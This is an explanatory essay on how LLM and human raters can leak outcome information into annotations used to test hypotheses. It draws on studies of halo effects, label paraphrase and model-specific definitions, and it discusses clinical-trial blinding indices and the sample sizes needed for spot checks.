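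The Text Bottleneck Model produced at least one concept whose correlation with the label was above 0.60 on 4 of the 10 tasks, all of them news topics. The highest correlation for any screened feature was 0.59. But this check misses a concept that paraphrases the label if the rater is bad at recognising what the label describes. On the sarcasm task, "mock sincerity" is close to a definition of sarcasm, yet its correlation with the label stayed below the threshold. It reached 0.713 by itself, slightly more than the 0.705 of the full list of six concepts.

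Human raters noticed leakage that the correlations did not show. Wang and colleagues asked 38 online participants to rate how much each feature gives away the answer, and four of the six sarcasm concepts got the worst possible score. On all ten tasks, participants thought the screened features gave away less.

### Do people and models apply the definitions in the same way?

For two of the tasks, sarcasm and science and technology news, Wang and colleagues also recruited 194 people to apply the definitions themselves. At least three people judged each feature on the same 25 texts. The average kappas were:

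| Task | Agreement between | Text Bottleneck Model | Screened features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Pairs of people | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Sarcasm | The model and the majority of people | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Science and technology | Pairs of people | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Science and technology | The model and the majority of people | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The sarcasm concepts are the most suspicious. The model's ratings predict sarcasm fairly well, but people who apply the same written definitions often disagree with it, as would happen if there were a leak. However, the people disagreed with one another just as much, so their ratings are not a stable reference for judging the model's. These results suggest only that the concepts are unreliable and that their wording is vague enough to let a rater answer a different question, such as whether the text seems sarcastic. Showing that the model did so would require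 testing whether its ratings predict sarcasm better than people's ratings of the same concepts, and the audit's 25 texts per concept are too few for that.

Agreement on the screened features is high partly because some of them are text patterns, such as whether an article contains a final score, which a computer checks by exact matching. For those features, the comparison tests whether people can follow a mechanical rule, not how well a language model judges.

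Only five of the screened features on the science and technology task both required judgment and had enough human ratings to analyse. On these, agreement between the two models averaged a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.39 between people. The models agreed more than the people did on four of the five. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share blind spots, since models trained on overlapping text may make the same mistakes.

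Selection could also produce the gap. These features had been screened for agreement between models but not between people, so we should expect high model agreement. The nine Text Bottleneck concepts on the same task, which had not been screened this way, showed almost no gap (0.42 for models and 0.45 for people). On sarcasm, the models agreed less than the people did (0.18 against 0.27). It is plausible that the models share blind spots, but five features are too few to establish this.

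It matters whether models share mistakes because the screen assumes that they don't. Wang and colleagues show that if two raters each make independent random mistakes at a rate η, a kappa of at least κ implies

$$\eta \le \frac{1-\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

If two raters make mistakes independently, a kappa of 0.70 means an error rate of at most 8.2%. Leakage breaks this assumption because it makes both raters' mistakes depend on the outcome.

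The yes/no rater from the last section got 10% of headlines wrong, always in the direction of the predictor's call. Two such raters, each making their own mistakes, have a kappa of 0.68, while two raters who get 10% wrong at random have a kappa of 0.64. If the leaky raters respond to the same cue and make identical mistakes, their kappa is 1. Leakage therefore raises agreement between models, and a screen based on agreement can't remove it.

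Another limit of the study is that each accuracy figure comes from a single split of the data into training and test texts. Retraining the final classifier changed the results by less than half a point, but Wang and colleagues did not rerun the search for features, and a second search could have produced a different list.

### The most accurate rater and a possible shortcut

Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee less leakage. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026), a student-workshop paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, compares four sets of political labels for the same 1,265 news articles. Experts at AllSides, a website that rates the slant of news, labelled each article left, centre or right. The other three sets came from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini, and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 2,000 expert-labelled examples. The fine-tuned model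 came closest to the experts, with an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for Llama and 0.50 for the untuned GPT-4o-mini.

Chatterjee then estimated how an article's sentiment towards each of nine groups of topics affected its label, adjusting for which topics the article covered. The sentiment scores were the same in every comparison, so any difference between the estimates came from the labels. Neither the experts' labels nor Llama's showed a significant effect for any group. The fine-tuned model's labels showed three significant effects, and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's showed one, although the abstract presents the fine-tuned model as the only annotator with such effects. For example, positive sentiment about social issues such as immigration and abortion moved the fine-tuned model's labels to the left, whereas the estimate for the experts was to the right, though not significant.

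Chatterjee interprets this as shortcut learning. Tone and ideology are correlated in the training articles, and the fine-tuned model may have learned to infer ideology from tone more directly than experts do. F1 wouldn't reveal this, because a shortcut that usually leads to the right label raises F1. If this interpretation is correct, the model's labels contain information about sentiment that the articles' true ideology doesn't, and they would leak in any study whose outcome depends on sentiment.

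However, the evidence is thin. Of the 36 estimates (nine groups of topics for each of four sets of labels), about two would be significant by chance if sentiment had no effect, and Chatterjee found four. The largest was 0.023 of the distance between neighbouring categories for a one-unit change in sentiment. On foreign affairs and climate, the estimates for the fine-tuned model (−0.013) and the experts (−0.014) were nearly the same, though only the model's was significant. The estimates for social issues are based on only 22 articles.

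Chatterjee acknowledges that the study may be too small to detect effects in the experts' labels. Llama also produced the sentiment scores, and no human checked them, so they may contain errors. General-purpose models that rate hypotheses usually haven't had this kind of fine-tuning. But a researcher who fine-tunes a rater to match human labels shouldn't treat the improved agreement as evidence against leakage.

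### Cues that should not affect the rating

An experimenter can test for absorbed signal more directly by changing an irrelevant cue while keeping the rated feature fixed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) did this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the business model being evaluated. The famous names shifted the language model's annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points.

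This shows that a rating can respond to information outside the feature's definition, but the sample was small (the reported test statistic implies about 60 ratings). An experienced investor's support is also arguably evidence of a good business model, which would make some of the shift reasonable. That argument doesn't apply to a feature like "mentions being surprised".

The best counter-evidence comes from an automated scoring system for students. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) uses 545 short answers to questions about handling difficult situations at work or in a team. The system scores each answer from 1 to 5 for skills such as collaboration, and is supposed to ignore writing quality. It uses GPT-5-series models to extract features from each answer and a regression to combine them into a score.

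Walsh and Ivan altered the answers and scored them again. Adding a sentence that named the skill being tested changed the average score by 0.01 standard deviations. Adding a summary of the scenario made answers 77% longer and changed the average score by the same amount. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered scores by 0.24 standard deviations. Random spelling errors had little effect until they affected more than 30% of characters. When the researchers paired answers with questions about a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69, so scores didn't depend only on the general impression an answer made.

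These results count against the idea that a language model inevitably responds to everything in a text. But the system had an advantage over most raters of hypotheses, because its developers had fitted it to 26,571 human-rated answers and designed it to reward specific behaviours. The results also come from a single system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

Some of the small effects could matter for an explained share. A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental raised scores by 0.16 standard deviations. Rewriting the answers at a higher reading level, from grade 10.5 to grade 13.2 on average, raised them by 0.10. If answers naturally vary in reading level by about this much and a predictor relies heavily on reading level, the leak would be close to the 0.1 that raised the explained share from 25% to 34% in the linear example. Walsh and Ivan reasonably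 call such effects very small, because they are asking whether students get fair scores.

### Several hypotheses in one prompt

Language models also show halo effects when they rate several attributes together. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for a Brazilian university entrance exam. Each model gave five scores per essay in a single response. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so a simple correlation between the scores doesn't establish a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for essay quality and rater harshness. The remaining differences in the scores were still correlated, at 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the models.

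Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the median correlation across six cheaper models, from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell in five of the six. Sunkavalli had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Some correlation may remain because the model still reads the whole essay each time and can form the same impression again.

Language models don't seem to be worse than people in this respect. Sunkavalli also had models score two sets of English essays that trained human raters had already scored on the same traits. The models' median correlation was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the second, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. These figures depend heavily on how the analyst fits the statistical model, and Sunkavalli regards the comparison with people as unresolved.

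A halo effect inflates the total share of the outcome that the ratings explain only if the overall impression carries extra information about that outcome. The essays in Sunkavalli's study had no separate outcome, so the study shows that ratings contaminate one another but not that they leak.

Researchers can still easily avoid some of the risk by asking about one property at a time. Movva and colleagues put only one property in each prompt, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion per request as its main procedure because of earlier reports of halo effects. Averaging scores from repeated requests does not replace this step. Sunkavalli found that it made scores more stable but not more accurate. In the linear example, averaging reduces the random error σ² but leaves λ unchanged, so more of the leak gets through.

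Asking separate questions can change the ratings in other ways. Pita compares studies in which GPT-4 looked for moral themes, including appeals to authority. When researchers asked about each theme separately, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as appealing to authority. When they listed all the themes and asked which applied, it reported far too many appeals to authority, and only 13% to 19% of its positive answers were right. The studies may have differed in other ways, but a researcher who changes the format should check the ratings against reference labels again.

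### The model's own idea of the feature

A language model also associates a meaning with "surprise" or "toxicity" before it receives the researcher's definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested how far a prompt can override that meaning. They gave nine models five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful language. With only the name of the category, the models were right 80.3% of the time on average, and adding the correct definition raised this to just 82.0%.

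Across the prompts Casanova and colleagues tried, extra instructions or examples corrected only 34.8% of the initial mistakes, and 20.8% of those a model had made with more than 90% confidence. They also asked each model to explain the category in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to the official definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between the collections.

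The definitions did affect the models' answers. When the researchers substituted narrow definitions from other collections, the models said "yes" 7 to 12 percentage points too rarely, and with the broadest definitions they said it 9 to 13 points too often. Their stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had, so a researcher can't use it to tell whether a model is applying the intended definition.

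A plausible source of leakage is a model that keeps using its own definition of a concept instead of the one it was given, for instance if its definition of surprise includes teasing. Casanova and colleagues' results show that a careful definition may not be enough to keep a model to the hypothesis. But they measured accuracy without relating the mistakes to any further outcome, so their results don't show that the mistakes inflate anything.

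### Wrong conclusions from model ratings

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers use ratings in regressions. The researchers repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared the conclusions from the models' labels with those from the original human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half.

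The error rates that Baumann and colleagues report don't measure how often ratings leak. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones, and random error can explain the missed effects. False effects are more suggestive of leakage, since random error creates a difference between two groups only by chance. However, Baumann and colleagues count an effect as false if it is significant with the model's labels but not with the human ones, and a little noise can move a result across the significance threshold when its p-value is close to 0.05. Wrong conclusions were most common near that threshold, where the error rate approached 70%.

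The results of Baumann and colleagues on deliberate manipulation are more relevant. Choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt let them produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no effect in the human labels, and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real effects. A researcher who picks the rater or prompt with the highest explained share is making the same kind of choice, perhaps without meaning to.

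### Memorised outcomes

A model may also have learned the outcome from its training data. This is called lookahead bias when the training data covers events that happened after the text was written. Two of the studies above checked whether models had memorised the texts, but not the outcomes. Casanova and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a comment and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. After adjusting for differences between the collections, they found that models that reproduced more of the text were not more accurate. Sunkavalli ran a similar test, with artificial essays as a control, and found no sign of memorisation in any of 22 pairings of model and essay collection.

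These results are reassuring about memorization of the texts, but they don't show whether models have learned the outcomes. A model can recite a headline without having learned how popular the story was, and the reverse is also possible. The risk depends mostly on how public the outcome is. A news site's internal click counts are unlikely to be in the training data, whereas election results and share prices almost certainly are.

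One way to check is to compare texts from before and after the end of the model's training data. If the ratings predict outcomes much better for the older texts, the reason may be memorisation, but it may also be changes in news topics and readers' tastes. The researcher should therefore check whether a predictor that never had access to the outcomes shows the same decline.

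## What does blinded annotation prevent, and what does it leave?

Blinding, or masking, means withholding information from raters so that it can't influence their ratings. Moustgaard (2020) reports that about 60% of clinical trials use it in some form. An annotation study can hide much more than the outcome, and most of it is easy to hide.

### What to hide from the rater

Hiding the outcome from raters prevents the most direct form of leakage. A language model's prompt should contain the definition and the headline but nothing about clicks. For human raters, the researcher should delete the click column and also shuffle the headlines if they are in order of popularity. Neither step prevents leakage from outcomes that a language model has memorised.

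The predictor's score also has to stay hidden from the annotator, even when the target is clicks, because the score is an estimate of clicks. The score can still affect the ratings through the way researchers batch the headlines. Suppose the news site sends out the 200 highest-scoring headlines for rating on Monday and the 200 lowest-scoring on Tuesday. A person who becomes stricter overnight will then rate the two groups differently for reasons unrelated to surprise. Mixing the batches prevents this. With a language model, the researcher can start a new conversation for each headline, so that the order makes no difference.

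The researcher has to keep the expected direction out of the instructions. It also has to stay out of the recruitment notice, where human raters might read that the study is about viral headlines. The editor who proposed the hypothesis shouldn't rate any headlines.

The editor has also seen the examples that the hypothesis came from, and may have learned to recognise the high-scoring type. People who haven't seen those examples should do the rating. For a language model, a fresh context removes the examples but not the tendencies behind the model's wording. A model that described a set of teasing headlines as "surprised" may also count teasing as surprise when it rates new ones. A different model has only the written definition to work from.

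Wang and colleagues criticise the Text Bottleneck Model for using the same language model to write and rate concepts. When they had a DeepSeek model rate the same concepts, its average agreement with the original rater was a kappa of only about 0.20, which suggests that the written definitions left much open to interpretation. Using a second model doesn't remove the risk, though, because it can have the same rating tendencies as the first.

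The researcher should also pick the prompt's worked examples of each answer from across the range of scores. If every "yes" example is a high-scoring headline and every "no" example is a low-scoring one, the rater learns to separate clickable headlines from dull ones.

Putting only one hypothesis in each request limits halo effects and also hides the full list, which can reveal the purpose of the study. Someone who sees "mentions being surprised", "withholds a key fact" and "addresses the reader directly" on the same form will probably guess that the study is about clicks. Human raters can rate all the headlines on one hypothesis before they see the next, or each person can rate just one hypothesis. The second option is safer but requires more people.

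### The evidence from clinical trials

The best evidence that blinding changes ratings comes from medicine. In a clinical trial, blinding hides each patient's treatment from the assessor who judges whether the patient has recovered. If the assessor's mistakes depend on the treatment, the trial's estimate of how well the treatment works will be wrong. An annotation study has the same problem when a rater's mistakes depend on clicks.

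*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 21 trials in which blinded and non-blinded assessors judged the same yes/no outcome, mostly in the same patients. For each trial, the review calculated an odds ratio (the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group) from each set of judgments. The non-blinded odds ratio was on average 0.64 times the blinded one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, a modest benefit, non-blinded assessors would on average report about 0.51.

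The non-blinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among treated patients but only 18% fewer among controls, so the error was differential. This was hard to detect from the agreement figures. In the 12 trials with such data, blinded and non-blinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have removed the difference between their estimated effects.

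The ratio for individual trials varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4, and non-blinded assessors gave the more favourable estimate in 15 of the 21 trials. Every trial also had some other possible explanation for the difference, such as one assessor seeing the wound itself and the other a photograph, although these didn't clearly affect the results. The bias appeared larger for clearly subjective outcomes (0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93), but the trend was not statistically significant. If it is real, blinding matters more for a hypothesis like "is intriguing" than for one like "contains a number".

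Results are similar for other types of outcome. For continuous outcomes, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that non-blinded assessment exaggerated treatment effects by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). For the time until an event such as fracture healing, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) reports that non-blinded assessors favoured the new treatment across seven trials comparing a new treatment with a standard one, with a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93).

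Four further trials in the 2014 review tended to show the opposite bias. They compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the established intravenous form. The non-blinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous form (ratio 1.33, interval 0.98 to 1.82), plausibly because they expected it to work better. If so, the bias depends on what the rater expects rather than what the researcher hopes to find. Across all eleven trials, the opposing biases partly cancelled, and the pooled ratio was 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12), which is compatible with no bias.

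Some studies have found no effect of blinding assessors, but they compared different trials, which may differ in many ways besides blinding. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases* gives a ratio of 1.01 for comparisons that combined subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, which leave an assessor little room for judgment and may have diluted any effect. Dilution can't explain the result in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, which covers 858 trials and reports a ratio of 1.01 for subjective outcomes alone. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence as moderate certainty for comparisons within the same trial and low certainty for comparisons between trials.

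A language model has no stake in whether a treatment works, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over. But its ratings can change with extra information in the prompt, as the experiment with famous investors showed. The news site could easily copy the within-trial design by having the same model rate the same headlines with and without the click counts, then comparing the two explained shares. The difference would measure how much leakage blinding to the outcome removes, but not how much remains.

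### Hiding part of the text

A rater who knows nothing about the outcome or the study still reads the whole text. Redaction removes or covers details in it, such as an author's name or a line that says "most shared today". In a 2012 review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, some team members blanked out every table, graph and passage in the trial reports that compared blinded with non-blinded results, before two others rated how subjective each trial's outcome was. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a guideline for reporting trials, asks researchers to describe such measures, for instance a flavouring that masks a drug's distinctive taste.

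Redaction works best when the researcher can list the revealing details in advance. In the interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts, a researcher could delete the names of camps, but a description of daily life in a camp would still reveal whether the speaker was a refugee or a host.

It may then be easier to specify which passages to keep than which to remove. In a two-step design, an extractor (a person or a language model) reads the full text and copies out the passages that bear on the hypothesis. A second rater judges the hypothesis from those passages alone. For example, suppose the hypothesis is "mentions slow service" and a restaurant review reads, "We waited forty minutes for the bill. The pasta was cold and we won't be back." The extractor copies only the first sentence, so the complaint about the pasta can't affect the second rater's judgment.

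But the extractor has read the whole review, and its choice of passages can reflect the overall impression of the review that the second step is meant to block. Suppose a predictor labels 500 reviews as favourable and 500 as unfavourable, and 100 in each group mention slow service. Another 120 in each group contain a remark such as "the place was packed", which doesn't meet the definition. The extractor finds all the real mentions, but it also copies the irrelevant remark from 60 unfavourable reviews and only 24 favourable ones, because it searches angry reviews more thoroughly for complaints.

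If the second rater wrongly accepts half of these remarks, it answers "yes" for 130 unfavourable reviews (26%) and 112 favourable ones (22.4%). The correct figure is 20% in both groups. The second rater treats both groups alike, so the whole gap comes from the extractor.

Requiring the extractor to copy the most relevant passage from every review, however weak the passage, would remove the gap between the groups. The second rater would then see all 120 irrelevant remarks in each group, accept 60 of them, and answer "yes" for 160 reviews (32%) in both groups. However, mistakes would rise from 42 to 120 and accuracy would fall from 95.8% to 88%, so a researcher who compared the two designs on accuracy alone would choose the original design, which leaks.

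If the extract is a summary, such as "customer furious about the wait", it passes the review's tone on to the second rater. Exact quotations are safer, and a computer can check that they appear in the text, but they may still contain angry wording. The strictest alternative is to replace the second rater with a fixed rule, like the text patterns that some of Wang and colleagues' features use. The rest of the text can't influence an exact match. But a rule that searches for "stunned" and "shocked" will miss subtler expressions of surprise, and its misses may be related to clicks.

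Some hypotheses depend on context that extraction removes. For example, "Great service, as always" is sarcastic if the rest of the review describes a disaster. The extractor has to decide whether the sentence is sarcastic before it can choose to copy it, so it has already rated the hypothesis with the full text in view.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much a list of narrowly defined features can miss on such tasks. Their screened features explained 27% of the signal on deceptive reviews and 30% on sarcasm, where they reached a balanced accuracy of 0.575, compared with 0.750 for a predictor that used the full text. The broader Text Bottleneck concepts explained 82% on sarcasm. Label paraphrase probably accounts for some of the difference, and leakage may too, but Wang and colleagues accept that their method also loses real signal when it lies in context and tone.

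Photographs of faces pose the same problem. A researcher can crop a picture to the mouth and ask whether the person is smiling, although the crop may still reveal the person's age. But nobody can judge whether a person "looks well groomed" without seeing most of the face. For hypotheses like this, the researcher has to show the whole input and check for leakage in other ways, such as editing the picture and seeing whether the rating changes.

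### Can a blinded rater guess the outcome?

Annotation has no equivalent of a drug trial's placebo, which can look identical to the real pill, because the rater has to read the same text that the predictor uses. If the news site's predictor can rank headlines with an AUC of 0.70, a language model trained on a vast number of headlines may be able to do something similar. When the target is the prediction *f(x)*, the headline determines it completely, so blinding can't hide it even in principle.

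The researcher can test how much a rater is able to infer by asking it to guess the outcome of each input. Some clinical trials ask patients or assessors to guess the treatment, and summarise the answers in a blinding index. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, propose a difference between two proportions. For headlines, it is

$$B = P(\text{guess "clicked"} \mid \text{clicked}) - P(\text{guess "clicked"} \mid \text{not clicked})$$

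The index is 0 if the guesses are unrelated to clicks, 1 if they are all right and −1 if they are all wrong. A rater who guesses "clicked" for 65% of clicked headlines and 35% of unclicked ones has an index of 0.30. For yes/no guesses, the AUC is (1 + *B*)/2, which is 0.65 for this rater. The rater's improvement over chance is three-quarters of the predictor's, so the rater can infer a large part of the signal that the hypotheses are supposed to explain.

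Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare this index with two older ones. The Bang index gives each group its own value, the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" answers included in the total. The James index runs from 0, when every guess is right, to 1, and gives the most weight to "don't know" answers. The three can disagree sharply:

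| Guesses | James | Bang (by group) | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half right, half wrong | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Half right, half "don't know" | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| All wrong | 1 | −1 and −1 | −1 |
| Acupuncture patients guessing real or sham treatment | 0.44 | 1 and −0.81 | 0.10 |
| Cardiologists guessing whether AI or a sonographer made an initial interpretation | 0.68 | 0.07 and 0.09 | 0.14 |

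The James index is a poor choice for annotation. It can't distinguish random guessing from a rater who is right whenever they give a definite answer. It also gives its best score to a rater who is always wrong, even though reversing that rater's answers would recover the outcome every time.

The Bang index can be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In the acupuncture trial, all 42 treated patients and 19 of the 21 in the sham group guessed they had received real acupuncture. The guesses hardly depended on the treatment, yet the treated group's Bang index was 1, which suggests a complete failure of blinding. A rater who guesses that every headline was clicked is equally uninformed, and the simple index correctly scores that rater 0.

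Petroff and colleagues recommend not offering "don't know" as an answer, because its use depends heavily on how staff ask the question. At two sites of the same heart trial, 29% and 72% of patients chose it. The cardiologists chose it 43% of the time, and their index of 0.14 excludes those answers. Splitting them equally between the two guesses, as Petroff and colleagues suggest for existing data, lowers the index to 0.08. A researcher can require a language model to guess every time, or ask it for a probability and calculate the AUC directly.

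The request for a guess shouldn't appear in the same conversation as the rating, because the rater would learn from it which outcome matters. Human raters should get the request only after finishing all their ratings.

### What a good guess means

Medical researchers rarely run this test. According to *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain*, an earlier review found that only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported one. One reason is that the results are hard to interpret. Sackett (2004), in *Turning a blind eye*, a letter to the *BMJ*, argued that guesses at the end of a trial do not distinguish failures of blinding from correct hunches about which treatment works. A patient who gets much better may reasonably conclude that the pill was the active drug.

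In a letter, Altman, Schulz and Moher (2004) also warned that a patient's outcome may influence the guess about which treatment the patient received. Senn (2004) went further and wrote that in a successful double-blind trial "there should be unblinding through efficacy". CONSORT later stopped requiring trials to report whether blinding had succeeded. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* criticises that decision for making the influence of patients' expectations harder to study.

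The same ambiguity arises when a rater guesses clicks. Suppose 20% of headlines mention surprise, and 58% of those beat the median, compared with 48% of the rest. A rater who identifies surprise perfectly and guesses "clicked" for exactly those headlines will do so for 23.2% of clicked headlines and 16.8% of unclicked ones. The rater's index is 0.064 even though the ratings contain no leakage, because the hypothesis is informative about clicks, much as a drug's effectiveness is informative about who took it.

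Trial researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking soon after patients join their groups, before the treatment has had time to work, as Petroff and colleagues advise. There is no such interval with headlines, but a researcher with reference labels can calculate the index separately for headlines that mention surprise and headlines that don't. For the perfect rater, the index is zero in both groups. If it is well above zero in either, the rater can detect something other than surprise that attracts clicks.

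This still shows only that leakage is possible. A careful rater may be sure that "What this dog dug up will change your weekend" will be popular and still answer "no" because the headline doesn't mention anyone being surprised. To find out whether the rater's knowledge affects its answers, the researcher has to check whether its mistakes are related to clicks.

Ratings can leak even if the rater's guesses about clicks are no better than chance. For example, a rater may mistake teasing for surprise without knowing that teasing attracts readers.

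## What can a human spot check show?

To find a rater's mistakes, a researcher needs reference labels from people who apply the written definition to a sample of headlines. Researchers usually label a small random sample and report one overall agreement figure, such as kappa. The same amount of labeling can reveal leakage if the researcher chooses the sample by the predictor's score and looks at which headlines the rater gets wrong.

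### What overall agreement leaves out

A large false effect can occur even with a kappa of 0.8, as in the yes/no example. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found the same problem in real data. They ran Google's Perspective toxicity classifier on 448,000 human-labelled comments from news sites. It was right 92% of the time, with an F1 of 0.79, but it was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity.

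The correlation behind this pattern was only 0.12, but it was enough to change a conclusion. When the researchers predicted toxicity from likes and identity disclosure, they found a small negative effect of likes using the tool's labels but no detectable effect using the human labels.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues also reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Most (85%) reported measures such as precision or recall, but only 19% mentioned that misclassified texts might introduce measurement error, and only one study corrected for it.

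### Comparing mistakes at high and low scores

A spot check can test for leakage almost directly by comparing the model's ratings of high- and low-scoring headlines that humans gave the same label.

The researcher sorts the test headlines by the predictor's score and draws random samples of equal size from the top and bottom halves. (Sampling from the top and bottom fifths usually makes a leak easier to see but gives little information about the headlines in the middle.) The researcher then shuffles the samples together and removes the scores, and people label each headline for one hypothesis without seeing the model's rating. If the published share is about actual clicks, the researcher should also compare clicked and unclicked headlines.

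Suppose people mark 150 headlines in each group as not mentioning surprise:

| Predictor's score | People say "absent" | Model says "present" | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 24 | 16% |
| Low | 150 | 9 | 6% |

To see whether chance could produce this gap, the researcher divides it by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} = \frac{0.16-0.06}{0.036} \approx 2.8$$

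Here *p* is the false-positive rate for the two groups combined, 33 out of 300. If the model's true rates were the same in both groups, a gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time.

The usual agreement figures would have looked acceptable. Suppose 20% of headlines mention surprise in both groups, and the model correctly labels all of them. With its false positives included, it labels surprise as present in 32.8% of high-scoring headlines and 24.8% of low-scoring ones, so surprise seems to be related to the score when it isn't. Yet the model's labels match human labels on 91% of headlines, with a kappa of 0.76.

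The researcher should make the same comparison for false negatives, the headlines that people mark "present" and the model marks "absent". Comparing the two groups' total error rates is not enough. In the yes/no example, both groups had the same error rate, but the mistakes were all false positives in one and all false negatives in the other.

### How many headlines to label

With only 25 "absent" headlines per group and the same error rates, the model would make about four mistakes in the high-scoring group and one or two in the low-scoring group. *z* falls to about 1.1, so the check would miss the leak. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −7 to 27 percentage points, which includes the 20-point gap in the yes/no example. A researcher with such a sample should report the interval instead of "no significant difference", because the sample rules out very little.

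For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of "absent" headlines needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 16% and 6%, this gives 150 per group. With 25 per group, the chance of detecting the gap is about 20%. Detecting a gap half as large, such as 13.5% against 8.5%, requires about 610 per group.

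If 20% of headlines mention surprise, people have to label about 188 per group to find 150 that don't. The other 38 per group are too few for a useful comparison of false negatives. Even if the model missed 8 of the 38 in the low-scoring group and 4 of the 38 in the high-scoring group, *z* would be 1.3.

Labelling extra headlines that the model rated "present" can turn up more "present" headlines, but it makes the false positive rate look too high and the false negative rate too low. This is because all false positives are among the headlines the model rated "present", and all false negatives are among the rest. The researcher can correct both rates by weighting each headline by the inverse of its chance of selection.

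Checking a list of 20 hypotheses with 375 headlines each takes 7,500 labels, or about 21 hours for one person at ten seconds per label. It also involves 40 comparisons, of which about two will be significant by chance even if nothing leaks. If the researcher corrects for this by dividing the 5% threshold by 40, *z* has to reach about 3.2, and the gap in the example is no longer significant. Alternatively, people can label the same headlines for every hypothesis, and the researcher can test whether each headline's total of mistakes in the suspected direction differs between the groups. This can detect a weak leak across the whole list, but it won't identify the hypotheses responsible.

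### Are people a safe standard?

The check assumes that human labels are close to the true values, but irrelevant information can also influence people's judgments. Thorndike (1920) noticed this in army officers' ratings of other men, where the correlations between supposedly separate qualities were "too high and too even". For three of the raters, physique had average correlations of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, reports a correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique in one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. Across eight judges, general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67 with flying ability, a specialised skill.

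As with the essay scores, the correlations alone don't establish a halo effect, since fit men may really have been better leaders. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) therefore ran an experiment with 118 students. Each student watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian with a noticeable accent. He was warm and respectful towards students in one interview and cold and distrustful in the other. The students then rated how much they liked him and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

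Average liking was 5.48 on an eight-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group found his accent appealing, but the overwhelming majority of the second found it irritating.

The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both recordings without sound to another 34 students. These students' ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions. This control can't rule out that his accent was softer when he was being friendly, so the result for accent is less certain.

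Students couldn't report the influence either. When the researchers asked some of them whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said it hadn't. The researchers asked others whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who saw the cold version believed that these had made them like him less. A researcher therefore can't rule out a halo effect by asking labellers whether they judged each feature separately.

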